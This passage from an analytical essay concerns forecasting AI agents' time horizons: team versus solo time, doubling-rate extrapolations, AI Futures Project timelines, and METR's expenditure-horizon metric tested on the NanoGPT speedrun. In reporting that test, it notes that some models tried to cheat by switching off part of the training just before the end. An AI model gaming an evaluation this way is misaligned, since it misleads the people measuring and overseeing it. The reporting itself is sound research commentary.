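where the two times are equal for a task of 40 hours. With this formula, a team horizon that doubles every 3.6 months implies a solo horizon that doubles every 2.6 months. That is faster, but the rate is still constant, so growth remains exponential.

Two projects are too few to establish a formula. Scalyr took ten years partly because the company kept improving a product it was selling. A larger team might have built the same system in five years, but that would shorten the wait by only one doubling.

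For comparison, if every tenfold increase in solo time added just one 40-hour working week to team time, the solo horizon would grow tenfold when the team horizon doubled from 40 to 80 hours. It would grow 100-fold with the next doubling and 10,000-fold with the one after that. Such growth would make a forecast in solo time almost useless.

### From 40 hours to 100 person-years

The table shows how long it would take to get from a 40-hour horizon to projects the size of Scalyr if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

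| Assumption | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents need a horizon as long as the whole project | 12.3 | 44 months |
| Difficulty follows team time, as in Newman's two projects | 9.0 | 32 months |
| Difficulty follows team time, and each tenfold increase in solo time adds a week | 2.2 | 8 months |
| An 80-hour horizon is enough for any project | 1 | 3.6 months |

Counting from November 2026, the first row gives the summer of 2030 and the last gives March 2027. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Every row assumes the same agents improving at the same speed, so the difference of more than three years comes entirely from assumptions about how work divides.

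The last row is the extreme version of Cotra's argument, which she doubts will fully work. It also depends on handoffs, which team time doesn't measure. Team time reflects how much of a project people can do at once, not whether someone new could take over the remaining work. For example, a project made up of 250 two-week steps in a row would take even the largest team nearly ten years, so it is very hard by Cunningham's measure. But if the handoffs worked, no agent would need a horizon longer than two weeks.

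Greenblatt's decomposed horizon, which compares an AI with people who replace each other every week, comes closer to measuring this. In a discussion of his Redwood Research post on the online forum LessWrong, he said that such a measure might be more consistent across different kinds of task, but that its real-world meaning would be harder to interpret. He suggested that forecasters could instead estimate the ordinary time horizon separately for each kind of task.

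One doubling is also too few if agents have to complete 80-hour tasks consistently, as Cotra required. Even an 80% success rate, which means failing one task in five, would require a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours if horizons at 80% success are still four to six times shorter than at 50%. That is three or more doublings away, or about a year.

The starting point may also be wrong. Naam estimates that the horizon for real work at OpenAI is 12 minutes. Reaching 80 hours from there would take nearly nine doublings, or 31 months at METR's pace, and he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that from June to October. If his figures are right, a forecast depends about as much on the choice of tasks as on whether projects can be divided.

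A large project also involves many kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the original study, wrote in a note for METR that horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The horizon for a skill that far behind would need to double five to seven times to reach software's current level. If a project needs that skill, people would have to do that part in the meantime.

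### Newman's extrapolation of 2025

Writing on Second Thoughts in 2025, Newman used METR's trend to estimate when AI could handle a project like Scalyr. The best models then had a horizon of about two hours, which left roughly 16 doublings. At the long-run rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach the required horizon at the beginning of 2035. He added a few years for the step from 50% success to full competence, so he expected fully automated software engineering in the late 2030s. If the doubling time had fallen to four months, as some evidence suggested, the estimate would be the early 2030s.

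Newman warned against taking these dates seriously because they rested on one graph from one study. Since then, the horizon has grown from about two hours to about 40, more than four doublings in just over a year. The seven-month trend would have produced about two doublings. So far, progress has followed his faster scenario, and restarting the extrapolation from 40 hours gives a date of 2030 for a 50% success rate.

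Newman's method may still be too optimistic if his own argument is correct. Extending the line assumes that going from one year to two is no harder than going from one hour to two. But he believes that larger projects require new skills, which would make the later doublings slower.

The original METR study's extrapolation was also too slow. It predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, but at the current pace the trend would reach that length by mid-2027.

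### Whether growth has started to accelerate

The doubling time in METR's trend has fallen by about 10% since Cunningham made his proposal public, from about four months to about 3.6. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that choices about method alone can change the figure by almost as much. So the trend hasn't yet shown the rapid acceleration that could occur if the conjecture is right.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although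 both are tenfold increases.

Cunningham's conjecture implies another flat stretch among very long tasks, where additional solo time adds little difficulty. Fithian's curve has no such stretch, but the 228 tasks included too few long ones to rule one out.

METR's way of choosing tasks may also hide the effect. METR excludes work that splits easily, so its long tasks are likely to be ones where a team has little advantage. The conjecture could therefore hold for ordinary projects even if it never holds for METR's tasks. Most of the longer tasks in the earlier suite also had no measured human times, as Cunningham himself has pointed out. If the estimates for those tasks were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

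### Forecasts that rely on faster growth

Kwa accepts that solo horizons will probably grow faster than exponentially at some point, because an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon. But he cautions against reading much into a horizon of months or years, partly because METR's tasks at the time left out the collaboration that most projects of that length require.

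Kwa also objects to how much some forecasts depend on the exact shape of the curve. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has a model that predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", roughly an AI that could replace a company's programmers. One parameter controls how far growth departs from an exponential. Kwa says that changing it can move the date from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for choosing its value.

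A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

3.6 × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

months. If every doubling is 10% quicker than the last (*r* = 0.9), agents get from 40 hours to 200,000 in 26 months, and their horizon becomes infinite after 36. If every doubling takes 10% longer (*r* = 1.1), they need 80 months. Cunningham's conjecture is a reason to expect *r* to be below 1, and Newman's argument about new skills is a reason to expect it to be above 1. Unfortunately, after two doublings the fast and slow cases are only about three weeks apart. With error bars as wide as METR's, nobody could tell them apart by then.

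The project's latest forecast relies on different evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even the most bullish member of the group gave the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both milestones differ from the Automated Coder, so these dates can't be compared directly with Kwa's range.

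Lifland and colleagues made the change mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026.

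They then tried several ways of extending the recent trend. One extrapolates "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, and gives July or September 2027. Another uses employees' estimates of how much AI helps them and gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when they keep only simulations in which AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, and a later date when they also require a modest speed-up in May.

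This forecast avoids the question of whether agents need a horizon of 80 hours or 100 person-years, since it measures the progress of a whole company, including both people and agents. The company could speed up greatly with agents doing most of the checkable work while people still divide it and choose its direction. To replace the people, agents would need the kind of judgment that was weak in METR's November tests, which came out ten days after the forecast. Opus 5.5's improvement over earlier models fits the forecast better, although one task is not much to extrapolate from.

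Outsiders can't check the main evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecast could be right, but it depends heavily on an estimate that METR considers very uncertain.

### Counting what the work costs

A time horizon doesn't measure how much an agent spends. An agent that finishes a week-long task for $50 gets the same credit as a team that spends $50,000 on it. This didn't matter much when one agent worked on short tasks, but a team can often raise its success rate slightly by using many more tokens.

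METR has proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains it as the budget at which people and an AI achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better choice for smaller budgets and people are for larger ones. The cost covers human labor, the AI model and any computing power for experiments. Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a July 2026 note for METR, surveys other measures that take spending into account.

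METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, that work would cost roughly $2,500.

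The AI models started from a version that people had already heavily optimized, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. Some models tried to cheat, for instance by switching off part of the training just before the end.

At the same hourly rate, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000, or about 1,700 hours. But this compares one short AI contribution with nearly two years of a community's work, and the test did not include the newest models.

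METR had each model work on its own. Single agents tend to do well with small budgets and fall behind as the budget grows, and a team might solve this problem. Suppose an agent can spend $3,000 on a 1.5% improvement and then runs out of ideas. If ten agents each found a different improvement of that size, they would achieve about 15% for $30,000. People would need about $37,500 for the same gain, so the expenditure horizon would be at least $30,000. If all ten agents found the same improvement, the team would have spent $30,000 on an improvement worth $3,750. This is a real risk because copies of one model often choose the same work.

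The measure would therefore show whether a large team is worth its cost, but it works only where improvement comes in small, measurable amounts, and half a compiler, for example, may be worth nothing. The measure also doesn't account for speed, and a company might pay more for agents than for people if the agents delivered a result in 29 hours instead of five years.

### What a test of a team would have to report

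METR measures the time horizon of one model paired with one scaffold. Some scaffolds can start subagents, so the distinction between an agent and a team isn't sharp. But METR doesn't report what a thousand copies of the same model could do with a shared database.

On some projects, the usual horizon figures understate what teams of agents can do. In March, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are a more extreme case. But in *CooperBench*, pairs of agents succeeded about half as often as one agent doing both jobs. No single correction would convert an agent's horizon into a team's, because teams do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others.

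A useful test would need many attempts, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt cost as much as Carlini's compiler, about $20,000, six attempts at each of 31 projects would cost $3.7 million. Measuring how long people take would cost even more. One attempt at a person-year of work takes 2,000 hours, or $300,000 at $150 an hour, so the human times will probably have to remain estimates.

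The results would be hard to interpret without a record of what the team had at the start. Milestones, fixed interfaces or a complete set of tests give the team part of the solution. Running the same project with and without these aids would show how much they helped. Testers should also record every human intervention, including small ones such as telling the agents what to finish first.

The fairest comparison for a team of agents is a single agent with the same total token budget. Otherwise, the team may appear better organized when it has only used more tokens. Testers should also report total cost and elapsed time separately, because a team may be faster without being cheaper, or may solve a task that a single agent couldn't solve however much it spent. Comparisons with people should include both solo time and team time, because a thousand agents that outperform one programmer may not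 outperform a good team of twenty.

Testers should also have a fresh team make changes to the finished program, because a passing score alone would miss what Naur cared about.

Testers could find out how short-lived the agents can be by giving a team the same project several times and replacing each agent after an hour of human-equivalent work in one run, a day in another and a week in a third. The total budget would stay the same, so a team would fail if it spent too much of it on getting new agents caught up. If teams did about as well with one-day agents as with one-week agents, even on a project ten times as large, the last row of the table would become a reasonable basis for a forecast. If the minimum workable time per agent grew in proportion to the size of the project, the first row would be closer to the truth.
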